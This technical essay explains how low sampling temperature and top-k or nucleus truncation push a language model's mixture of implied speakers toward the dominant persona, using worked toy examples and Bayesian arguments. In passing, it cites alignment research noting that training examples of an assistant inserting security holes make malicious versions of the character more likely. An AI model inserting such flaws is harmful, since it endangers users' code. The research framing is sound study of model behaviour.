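# How Sampling Temperature and Truncation Entrench a Language Model's Dominant Persona

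## How a language model picks its words and implies a speaker

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. A rule then picks a word, and the sampling temperature and truncation settings control how strongly the pick leans towards probable words. People usually adjust these settings to trade variety against reliability. Each picked word goes back into the model as input, and words carry information about who is writing them. A rule that keeps picking probable words might therefore also gradually settle what sort of speaker the rest of the text will have.

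### The generation loop

Models work in tokens, units of text that are a word or part of one. The context is all the text the model conditions on at a given moment. For any context the model outputs a next-token distribution: one probability for every token in its vocabulary, adding up to 1. The network itself does nothing more than that. The rest is a short loop around it, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe roughly as follows:

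1. Feed the context to the model and get the next-token distribution.
2. Draw one token from it.
3. Append that token to the context.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop at an end-of-text token or a length limit.

Suppose a user types "The sky this morning looks" and the loop adds "cloudy". On the next pass, the context is six words long. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, receives the sixth word in the same form as the five the user typed.

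The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write this as

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Unbiased sampling draws from the next-token distribution unchanged in step 2, so the loop produces each complete text with the probability the model assigns to it. Temperature and truncation both change that distribution, for a practical reason. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make little sense. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is large enough that unbiased sampling occasionally picks one, and the odd word then stays in the context permanently. Holtzman and colleagues call this region of the distribution the "unreliable tail".

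### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

A model with a toy vocabulary of five tokens might give these probabilities for the next token after "The sky this morning looks": cloudy 0.40, grey 0.25, clear 0.20, bruised 0.10, feverish 0.05. Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x, and q(x) is the probability that the sampling rule draws it. Under unbiased sampling, q and p are the same.

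Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T), with the sum over all tokens y

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.275. Dividing by that total gives cloudy 0.16 / 0.275 = 0.582, while feverish drops to 0.0025 / 0.275 = 0.009. Temperatures above 1 do the reverse: at T = 2, cloudy falls to 0.30 and feverish rises to 0.11. (Software usually divides the network's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. The result is the same.)

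Top-k sampling is a form of truncation, which removes the less probable tokens before the draw. It keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales them:

q(x) = p(x) / S if x is among the k most probable tokens, and 0 otherwise, where S is the total probability of the tokens kept

With k = 3, the rule keeps cloudy, grey and clear. Their probabilities add up to 0.85, so the probability of cloudy becomes 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.471, and the probabilities of bruised and feverish become 0.

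Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, uses the same formula but keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the running totals are 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95, so it keeps four tokens. "Bruised" is the fourth, and its probability becomes 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105, while "feverish" is dropped. Holtzman and colleagues proposed the method because the size of the set changes from one position to the next. If a single token has probability 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only that token, whereas top-k with k = 3 would also keep two poor alternatives. The same top-k setting discards nearly all the good options when a hundred nouns are about equally good.

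Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here cloudy. Temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding as T goes to 0, and at T = 0.1 cloudy already has a probability of 0.99. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable text overall, because a less likely token can lead to much likelier ones later.

| Token | Unbiased | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, 0.9 | Greedy |
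|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | 0.400 | 0.582 | 0.471 | 0.421 | 1 |
| grey | 0.250 | 0.227 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0 |
| clear | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0 |
| bruised | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| feverish | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0 |

The bottom row gives the entropy, −Σ q(x) ln q(x), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Low entropy means a predictable next token. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) identified three properties that top-k, nucleus and low-temperature sampling share. All three methods lower the entropy and keep the tokens in their original order of probability. They also preserve what the paper calls slope, which means that the gaps between the log-probabilities of the tokens that remain stay in the same proportion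 to one another.

The methods differ in how they affect the ratio between the probabilities of two surviving tokens. Cloudy is originally 1.6 times as probable as grey. Truncation leaves that ratio unchanged, whereas a temperature of 0.5 squares it to 2.56. The same temperature raises the ratio of cloudy to feverish from 8 to 64. Low temperature still leaves every token possible, while truncation removes some entirely.

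A user can also combine temperature and truncation, and then their order matters. If a temperature of 0.5 comes first, the running totals become 0.582, 0.809 and 0.955, and a nucleus threshold of 0.9 also removes "bruised".

### A mixture of speakers

The five probabilities could describe one author with broad tastes. They could equally describe uncertainty about who the author is. Suppose the prompt leaves two candidates, a weather forecaster with probability 0.6 and a poet with probability 0.4, each with their own habits:

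| Token | Forecaster | Poet | Mixture | Forecaster's weight after this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| grey | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| clear | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| bruised | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| feverish | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The mixture column reproduces the original distribution exactly. For cloudy the sum is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.40. In general,

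p(x) = Σ w(z) · p(x | z), with the sum over all personas z

A persona z is a kind of speaker or character whose way of writing the model can continue, and p(x | z) is the probability that this persona would write x next. The persona weight w(z) is the probability, given the context so far, that z is the speaker. The dominant persona is the one with the largest weight at a given moment. All these quantities depend on the context, but the formula omits it for readability.

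Once the loop has appended a token, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

new w(z) = w(z) · p(x | z) / p(x)

If the token is "cloudy", the forecaster's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 0.90. If it is "grey", the weight becomes 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.36, and the poet becomes the dominant persona. A single fairly ordinary word can change which persona is dominant while the weights are still close.

Bayes' rule is easier to follow over a long text in terms of odds. The forecaster starts at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and each token multiplies the odds by p(x | forecaster) / p(x | poet). "Cloudy" has a ratio of 6, so the odds become 9, which is a weight of 0.90 again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. Most tokens change the odds far less than "cloudy" does, because both speakers write words like "the" about equally often, but small changes add up. If the tokens favour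 the forecaster by an average of 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm), 200 of them add 10 nats and multiply the odds by about 22,000.

Before the formula was applied to characters, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They treated each training document as the product of a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which moves from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model must estimate the concept. As examples accumulate in a prompt, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, until only the right concept's term is left in the sum. Their proof covers an artificial family of text sources and requires the examples to separate the right concept from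 its rivals by more than the error that an unnatural prompt format introduces. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the same idea as a sum of products, with one factor for inferring the hidden variable and another for predicting the next token given that variable. The hidden variable there can be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression problem.

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus published the essay *Simulators*. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, safety researchers had spent the previous decade debating whether an advanced AI should be an agent with its own goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that language models such as GPT are instead simulators, which can produce a character of any of these kinds without being one. Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reached a related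 position a few months later. It treats training text as the work of a population of authors, each with beliefs and desires. The model starts with no commitment to any one author, and the context narrows down who the author could be. Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) made the Bayesian reading explicit by describing a model as having a prior over the processes it can simulate, which a prompt updates in a roughly Bayesian way.

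Shanahan and colleagues brought Janus's vocabulary into an academic paper. They say a dialogue system maintains a "superposition of simulacra", which they define as a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far. They take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to the individual characters. They define the simulator as the base model together with its sampling loop, so changing the temperature changes the simulator even though the network stays the same.

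*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the current form of this view. Marks and colleagues credit the view to Andreas, Janus and Shanahan's group, among others. Training on text teaches a network to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in the data. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, then refines one of them, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant. If an example shows the Assistant inserting security holes into code, malicious or sarcastic versions of the character become more likely. Post-training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so the conversation can shift it further.

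Their examples of evidence come from training data and prompts. The argument about sampling applies the same reasoning to the tokens the loop has just added, a source they do not single out. Whether real models follow the mixture formula closely enough for this to work is a separate, disputed question.

### Lock-in within a text, variety across texts

Suppose the forecaster's weight in some text has reached 0.9999. The next token will almost certainly be one that a forecaster would write, which will raise the weight slightly further, and the text is very unlikely to turn into poetry. This state, called lock-in, occurs within a single text and is different from a loss of variety across a collection of texts. Measuring variety requires running the same prompt many times and counting how often each persona appears.

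Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a person playing 20 questions with a chatbot. The chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object, but it hasn't chosen one. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, and each rules out more objects. When the player asks at the end what the object was, the chatbot names one. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well.

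Unbiased sampling normally produces lock-in and leaves variety intact, and the forecaster and poet show why. Average the forecaster's new weight over the five possible tokens, counting each as often as unbiased sampling draws it:

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 0.66 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.60

This average of 0.6 is the weight the forecaster had at the start. The average would match the starting weight for any personas and any probabilities, because Bayes' rule divides by p(x), unbiased sampling draws x with probability p(x), and the two factors cancel. So the average weight across many texts stays at 0.6 after one token and after a thousand. Each single text, however, drifts towards a weight of 0 or 1, provided the two speakers write differently enough to tell apart. For these weights to average 0.6, about 60 percent of the texts must end up with the forecaster and 40 percent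 with the poet, which are the proportions that the prompt implied.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this property as a measuring tool. In their simplest case, a small network learns to predict coin flips. Each training sequence comes from a coin with its own hidden bias, and all biases are equally likely. When the trained network generates a long sequence without interference, the share of heads settles on some value, as if the network had picked a coin with that bias. When it generates many sequences from an empty prompt, these values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, which recovers the range of biases it learned from. After a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, the values cluster around 0.18, with some spread. Aswadi and colleagues say nobody knows whether the method carries over to large language models.

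Variety can be small before the loop starts if the prompt or post-training has already given one persona nearly all the weight. Even unbiased sampling would preserve that imbalance. The cancellation that keeps the average steady depends on drawing tokens with probability p(x). Under a low temperature or truncation, the loop draws them with probability q(x), while Bayes' rule still divides by p(x). Does the sampling rule therefore change which persona becomes dominant, and how fast?

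## Why low temperature favours the leading persona

A low temperature can do both, if four things hold of the model and its sampler:

1. The next-token distribution is a mixture over personas, in which each persona counts in proportion to its weight.
2. The model takes the tokens it has written as evidence about the speaker, just as it takes the tokens of the prompt.
3. The sampler draws the dominant persona's typical tokens more often than the model's own probabilities imply.
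4. The model makes no correction for the sampler. It updates the persona weights as though every token had come from the unaltered next-token distribution.

Together these premises create a feedback loop. If one persona has a small lead, the sampler draws its typical tokens slightly too often, and each of those tokens increases the persona's weight by Bayes' rule. The extra weight makes the same tokens more probable at the next step, where the sampler again draws them too often. In numerical terms, the loop is fairly weak at moderate temperatures.

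### What the premises ask for

Xie and colleagues proposed the mixture view for tasks, and Marks and colleagues for characters. The other premises concern the generation loop.

A model can be wrong to treat its own output as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a guessing game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that an opened box contains the prize. The model then has to choose without the expert's knowledge. It picks a box at random, say box 1, adds that choice to its context, and infers with certainty that the prize is in box 1. The inference would be sound if the expert had chosen, but the model only guessed.

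Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, a term from causal inference for values set from outside. An intervention carries no information about what would normally have caused it, so the model's belief about the boxes stays at one half.

Personas are a less clear-cut case than prizes, because nothing outside the text determines who its speaker is. If the model treated its own tokens as interventions, the forecaster's weight would stay at 0.6 throughout, and the speaker would be drawn afresh for each token, producing a jumble of forecaster and poet. Learning from its own tokens gives the text a single speaker, and it causes bias only when the sampler draws from a distribution other than the model's own.

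Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that lowering the temperature concentrates any single next-token distribution, unless all its tokens are equally probable. The most probable token gains probability, and the usual measures of spread fall. Premise 3 is about personas, so it also requires the most probable tokens to be ones that the dominant persona uses more than its rivals do. They often are, because the dominant persona supplies the largest share of the mixture, but a rival with very predictable habits can make its own tokens the most probable. Truncation usually biases the draw in the same direction as low temperature.

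Lowering the temperature concentrates the distribution over each next token, but it doesn't always concentrate the distribution over whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro construct a language of two-token texts in which the total entropy falls, then rises, then falls again as the temperature drops. The entropy rises because lowering the temperature favours a first token after which the second is hard to predict.

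The model lacks a correction for temperature, which is applied after the network has computed its probabilities and is not stated in the context. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) studies the pure case, using an artificial language simple enough to yield exact next-token probabilities. It applies the temperature to these probabilities one token at a time. After each draw, the next probabilities are again those of the original language, whatever the temperature. The paper presents this as the counterpart of a model that has learned its language perfectly and does not adjust for being sampled at a different temperature.

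A trained network might do better, because text sampled at a low temperature looks different from text that people write, and the network could respond to the difference. Experiments would need to test whether real networks do this, as well as whether they have the mixture and learn from their own tokens. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that as a Llama base model with 70 billion parameters generated text, its next-token entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 but fell at lower temperatures. The loop would produce such a fall, but so would other kinds of self-reinforcement that don't involve a speaker.

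### The expected weight

Suppose the premises about the model hold and the sampler draws tokens from some distribution q. Averaging the updated weight of persona z over the tokens, each as often as the sampler draws it, gives

expected new w(z) = w(z) · Σ q(x) · p(x | z) / p(x), with the sum over all tokens x

Under unbiased sampling q(x) and p(x) cancel and the sum is 1, which is the steady average that the forecaster and the poet showed.

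Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value is always its present value. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain why a Bayesian predictor's predictions should have this property, using a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported results. Suppose a model makes up results for the missing patients, one at a time, with each result fed back in. On average, this should not change its prediction for the next real patient, because the made-up results contain no information that is new to the model. If the prediction does shift on average, the model has created knowledge out of nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

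The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between fixed limits must converge, and this theorem underlies the drift of each text towards a weight of 0 or 1. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a general form of the procedure that Aswadi and colleagues used on coin flips.

Real language models satisfy the identity only approximately. Falck and colleagues found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in the context. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Such drift could raise or lower a persona's weight even without sampling bias, so a rise in the dominant persona's weight at low temperature is weak evidence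 of a temperature effect unless it is compared with the same prompt at temperature 1.

When q differs from p, a rearrangement of the identity shows where the change comes from:

expected change in w(z) = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · (weight of z after x − w(z))

Each token's contribution to a persona's average gain is how much the sampler over-draws the token multiplied by how much the token raises the persona's weight. A persona gains on average when the over-drawn tokens are, on balance, the ones that raise its weight, which is exactly premise 3.

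### Two personas and two words

The smallest possible example has two personas and two tokens, "yes" and "no". Persona A says "yes" with probability 0.7, and persona B says it with probability 0.3. Persona A starts with a weight of 0.6. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

The probability that the first token is "yes" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After a "yes", A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.54 = 0.778. After a "no", it becomes 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.46 = 0.391. At temperature 1 the expected weight is therefore

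0.54 × 0.778 + 0.46 × 0.391 = 0.600

At T = 0.5 the sampler squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so "yes" comes up with probability 0.2916 / (0.2916 + 0.2116) = 0.579. Both possible new weights are the same as before, because the model updates as though nothing had happened to the distribution. Only their frequencies differ:

0.579 × 0.778 + 0.421 × 0.391 = 0.615

The sampler draws "yes" about 4 percentage points too often, and A's expected weight rises by 1.5 points. A second token brings the expected weight to 0.625. The gains then shrink because in most texts one persona is soon far ahead and its weight has little room left to grow. The expected weight levels off at about 0.650.

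### Which persona wins

A persona wins a text if its weight tends to 1 as the text gets longer. In this example one of the two personas always wins, so the limit of A's expected weight equals the proportion of texts that A wins, which has an exact formula.

Let k be the number of "yes" tokens so far minus the number of "no" tokens. Each "yes" multiplies A's odds by 0.7 / 0.3 and each "no" divides them by the same factor, so A's weight, w_k, depends only on k. The weight w₀ is 0.6, w₁ is 0.778 and w₋₁ is 0.391. A text is a walk on the integers that moves up one for each "yes" and down one for each "no". D_k is the gap between neighbouring weights, w_(k+1) − w_k.

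The derivation takes three steps:

1. Under unbiased sampling the expected weight does not move, so the possible gain and the possible loss must balance: p(yes) · D_k = p(no) · D_(k−1). Hence p(yes) / p(no) = D_(k−1) / D_k. At the start this is 0.209 / 0.178 = 1.17, which agrees with 0.54 / 0.46.
2. Temperature raises the ratio of two token probabilities to the power 1/T. The sampler's ratio of "yes" to "no" is therefore D_(k−1)^(1/T) / D_k^(1/T).
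3. Let h_k be the chance that A wins from position k. This chance must equal its own expected value one token later, so it obeys the same balance as in step 1, with the sampler's probabilities in place of the model's. Its gaps are therefore proportional to D_k^(1/T). Far down the line h_k is 0, and far up it is 1.

Adding up the gaps below the starting point and dividing by all of them gives

chance that A wins = Σ D_k^(1/T) over k below 0, divided by Σ D_k^(1/T) over all k

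At T = 1, the gaps below the start add up to w₀, which is 0.6, and all the gaps add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the corresponding sums of squares are 0.0907 and 0.1396, and their ratio is 0.65. As T approaches 0, the largest gap, between 0.391 and 0.6, increasingly outweighs the others. It lies just below the start, so A's chance approaches 1. Greedy decoding gives the same result. "Yes" is the more probable token at the start, and each "yes" makes it more probable still, so the text never contains a "no".

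| Temperature | Chance that the first token is "yes" | A's expected weight after one token | Texts that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.592 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.600 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.557 | 0.607 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.615 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.690 | 0.658 | 75% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0.778 | 100% |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 changes the winner in about one text in twenty. In this example, a temperature of 0.7 does not eliminate the minority persona. The large effects occur near greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect, giving B more texts than the prompt implied.

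Low temperature favours whichever persona is ahead, and the lead can change early. If the first token is "no", A's weight falls to 0.391 and B takes the lead. A then wins 39 percent of texts at T = 1, but only 34 percent at T = 0.5 and 24 percent at T = 0.2. At low temperature, a chance early token therefore affects the outcome more than the evidence it provides would justify.

### Small personas lose most

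Real personas usually differ only slightly in how often they use any one token. When the evidence per token is weak, the formula simplifies, because the gap D_k is then nearly proportional to w(1 − w), where w is A's weight at that point. At T = 0.5 the sum of squared gaps turns into an integral of w(1 − w), equal to w²/2 − w³/3 up to the starting weight and to 1/6 over the whole range. Dividing one by the other gives

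chance of winning at T = 0.5 → 3w² − 2w³

For a starting weight of 0.6 this is 0.648, almost the same as in the yes/no example. So the modest size of the shift does not depend on the personas being so easy to tell apart.

The same expression gives the chance of a majority in a best-of-three vote when each vote goes to the persona with probability w. At T = 0.2 the corresponding vote is best of nine. Adding votes favours the stronger persona, and weaker personas lose a larger fraction of their share. A persona that starts at 40 percent of the texts falls to about 35 percent at T = 0.5. One that starts at 10 percent falls to about 2.8 percent, losing nearly three quarters of its share. At T = 0.2 it accounts for fewer than one text in a thousand.

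A user who looks at single outputs would hardly notice the move from 60 to 65 percent in the table, but someone who samples thousands of texts to find unusual speakers would see that most of them had disappeared.

### Why the shift isn't larger

Halving the temperature squares the probability of each possible next token, and the sampler rescales at every step. If it instead squared the probability of every complete text and rescaled once at the end, the personas' starting odds would be squared too, because their outputs hardly overlap in a long text. Odds of 60 to 40 would become 36 to 16, and A would produce 69 percent of texts. At T = 0.2, this whole-text method would give A 88 percent, while token-by-token sampling gives 75.

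*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves in general that the two procedures produce different distributions. Sharpening whole texts favours a token that leads to a few very probable continuations. Low-temperature sampling uses only the token's current probability, which sums over all its continuations, so it can favour a token with many individually improbable ones. In the yes/no example, the token probabilities are 0.54 and 0.46. These are much closer to even than 0.6 and 0.4 because each persona sometimes uses the other's favourite word, so squaring them widens the gap less.

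A sampler could apply temperature without favouring either persona by drawing the persona first, A with probability 0.6, and then writing the entire text from that persona's own distribution at T = 0.5. Persona A would say "yes" about 84 percent of the time instead of 70, so its texts would be more uniform, but A would still write exactly 60 percent of them. Ortega and colleagues note that drawing an action from a mixture is equivalent to drawing the hidden variable first and then acting on it, so at temperature 1 this procedure gives the same results as ordinary sampling. The results differ at other temperatures because an ordinary sampler receives only the mixture, which combines uncertainty about who is speaking with the speaker's own variety. A low temperature therefore reduces both.

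The result also depends on the mixture premise. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes an alternative, Bayesian model selection, in which the model predicts from only the single most probable hypothesis. In the example, such a model would start by saying "yes" with probability 0.7, as though A were certain, and would switch to B's habits only when B became more probable. Repeating the derivation with these probabilities gives A 70 percent of the texts at temperature 1 and 84 percent at 0.5, so the model itself would favour the dominant persona even before the temperature was lowered. If models average over personas only imperfectly, the shifts in the table could be too small.

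Aswadi and colleagues suggest investigating such questions in a controlled setting by training a small network on a known mixture of behavioural personas and using its generated texts to track the mixture weights. They propose this for studying how narrow training on bad examples can cause general misbehaviour, but running the same network at several temperatures would test the win rates directly.

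### How fast the text locks in

Temperature has a much larger effect on speed. Once A is nearly certain, the model assigns "yes" a probability close to 0.7. A "yes" adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847 nats to A's log-odds, and a "no" subtracts the same amount. At T = 1 the average gain per token is (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.847 = 0.339 nats. At T = 0.5 the sampler draws "yes" with probability 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845, and the average gain rises to 0.584 nats. Under greedy decoding every token is a "yes", so the gain is 0.847 nats.

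With weaker evidence the differences grow. If A says "yes" 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent, halving the temperature almost exactly doubles the speed, and greedy decoding multiplies it by ten:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30%: gain in nats per token | 0.339 | 0.584 | 0.847 |
| Tokens to go from weight 0.99 to 0.9999 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| A 55%, B 45%: gain in nats per token | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.201 |
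| Tokens to go from weight 0.99 to 0.9999 | 230 | 116 | 23 |

The token counts are averages, and the greedy ones ignore the fact that weights move in whole steps.

Under unbiased sampling, if the model gives persona A a weight of 0.99, one in a hundred texts that reach this point will still switch to B. At T = 0.5, the best-of-three formula puts the figure at about 3 in 10,000. The model's 0.01 weight on B then overestimates the chance of a switch by a factor of about thirty.

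## How top-k and nucleus sampling shut out minority personas

A low temperature leaves every token possible, so a persona that has become very unlikely can still return. But if truncation removes the only tokens that would point to a particular persona, that persona can never take over the text, no matter how many texts the user samples.

### A signature word below the cut

Suppose persona A has a weight of 0.9 and uses five shared words equally often. Persona B has a weight of 0.1. Half the time B uses a signature word that A never uses, and otherwise it uses the same five words equally often. As before, the numbers are illustrative. The next-token probabilities are

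signature word: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

each shared word: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19

Under unbiased sampling, the signature word opens 5 percent of texts and identifies B as the speaker. In B's other texts it comes later, so after n words it has appeared in 10% × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) of all texts. This share approaches the 10 percent implied by the prompt as n grows.

Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, four shared words make 0.76 and five make 0.95, so the rule drops the signature word. The text can then contain only shared words. B uses each of them half as often as A does, so every word halves B's odds:

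| Shared words so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's weight | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.0035 |

The signature word becomes less probable as B's weight falls, so it never gets back into the nucleus. B wins no texts at all.

A temperature of 0.5 without truncation would cut the signature word's probability at the first step from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent, and B would write about 1.8 percent of texts. That is a severe reduction, but a user who sampled 10,000 texts would still get about 180 by B.

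### The missing word as evidence

The fall to 0.0035 is unjustified because the sampler had excluded B's signature word. The word would have been absent under either persona, so its absence was no evidence of which one was writing. If the sampler had allowed the word, the fall would have been correct, because B would avoid it five times in a row in only one text in 32, whereas A always avoids it.

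A model that corrected for truncation would rescale each persona's probabilities over the permitted words. B's probability for each shared word would become 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, the same as A's, so B's weight would stay at 0.1. The model still couldn't write the signature word while truncation was on. But if the user switched truncation off after five words, B would produce 10 percent of the continuations, compared with 0.35 percent under the ordinary update.

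Nucleus sampling excludes B's signature word whenever B's weight is 0.2 or less, because the shared words then have a total probability of at least 0.9. A persona that starts above this level can drop below it by chance. If B starts at 0.4, its signature word can still be sampled for the first two words. If both are shared words, B's weight falls to 0.14 and the signature word can no longer be sampled. B therefore becomes the persona in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30 percent of texts instead of 40.

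B is shut out completely only if every surviving word counts against it. The forecaster and the poet are a milder case. Top-k with k = 3 removes "bruised" and "feverish", the poet's most distinctive words, but keeps "grey", which the poet also uses more than the forecaster does. The forecaster's expected weight after one word rises from 0.60 to 0.68. A temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.71, so truncation favors the forecaster less here.

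### Flat and peaked distributions

Two other rules help show what drives the effect. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), sets its cutoff relative to the likeliest token: at a setting of 0.1, a token survives if it is at least a tenth as probable as that one. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability (from Hewitt, Manning and Liang, *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, 2022).

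In the table below, the flat distribution has 100 good words, each with a probability of 0.0096. The peaked distribution has one good word at 0.96 and four others at 0.009 each. In both, 10,000 nonsense words share the remaining probability.

| Rule | Good words kept, flat (of 100) | Good words kept, peaked (of 5) | Texts B wins in the signature-word example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 40 | 5, plus 35 nonsense words | 10% |
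| Nucleus, 0.9 | 94 | 1 | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 100 | 5 | 9.8% |

The top-k result in the last column depends on the example having only six words. If k were 5, B would win nothing. Nucleus sampling and min-p do the most harm when one word dominates. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "Trump" in a document that begins with "Donald", so nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation and makes a document about any other Donald impossible. At that setting, nucleus sampling can remove a word with a probability of nearly 5 percent because more likely words have already reached the threshold.

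Peaked distributions also become more common as a predictable persona takes over, so nucleus sampling and min-p keep fewer tokens as the minority persona's weight falls. Min-p at 0.1 shuts out persona B once its weight is below about 0.04, and epsilon sampling does so below about 0.002.

The truncation rules apply to each token separately, which penalises a persona with a varied vocabulary. Suppose B spread the half of its probability that goes to signature wording across 50 words. B would be as probable as before, but each word would have a probability of only 0.001, and nucleus sampling and min-p would remove all 50.

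*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how often truncation excludes words that people actually use. The study ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checked whether each token would have survived truncation. Top-k with k = 10 excluded about 18 percent of the tokens, and both k = 50 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 excluded about 8 percent. Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 excluded about 4 percent. To get close to that rate, nucleus sampling had to keep more than twice as many candidates on average as epsilon sampling did.

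Top-k sampling excludes some kinds of words more than others. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12 percent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". A persona that stands out by its subject matter would therefore lose more than one that stands out by its grammar. The study doesn't measure personas directly, and excluding one word matters less if the speaker has other ways to show who they are.

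### Temperature before the cut

When a user combines temperature with truncation, the order in which they are applied can affect whether a persona can still be sampled. As La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. Nucleus sampling and min-p depend on the tokens' probabilities, so the order can change which tokens they keep. Nguyen and colleagues apply temperature before the min-p cut, whereas the widely used program llama.cpp cuts first by default.

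Under min-p with fraction m, a token survives a cut made after temperature if

(p(x) / p_max)^(1/T) ≥ m, or equivalently p(x) / p_max ≥ m^T

where p_max is the probability of the most probable token. The signature word's ratio is 0.05 / 0.19 = 0.26. With m = 0.1 and T = 0.5, cutting after temperature requires a ratio of at least 0.32, so the word disappears. Cutting first requires only 0.1. The word survives, and temperature then reduces it to 1.4 percent. The same two settings therefore shut B out in one program and leave it a small chance in another.

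Nucleus sampling at 0.9 shuts B out when its weight is below 0.20, and applying T = 0.5 first raises that threshold to 0.26. A high temperature doesn't necessarily keep B's signature word in the nucleus. At T = 2 the word rises to 9.3 percent, but the shared words still add up to 90.7 percent, so the nucleus excludes it. If truncation comes before temperature, no temperature can restore the word.

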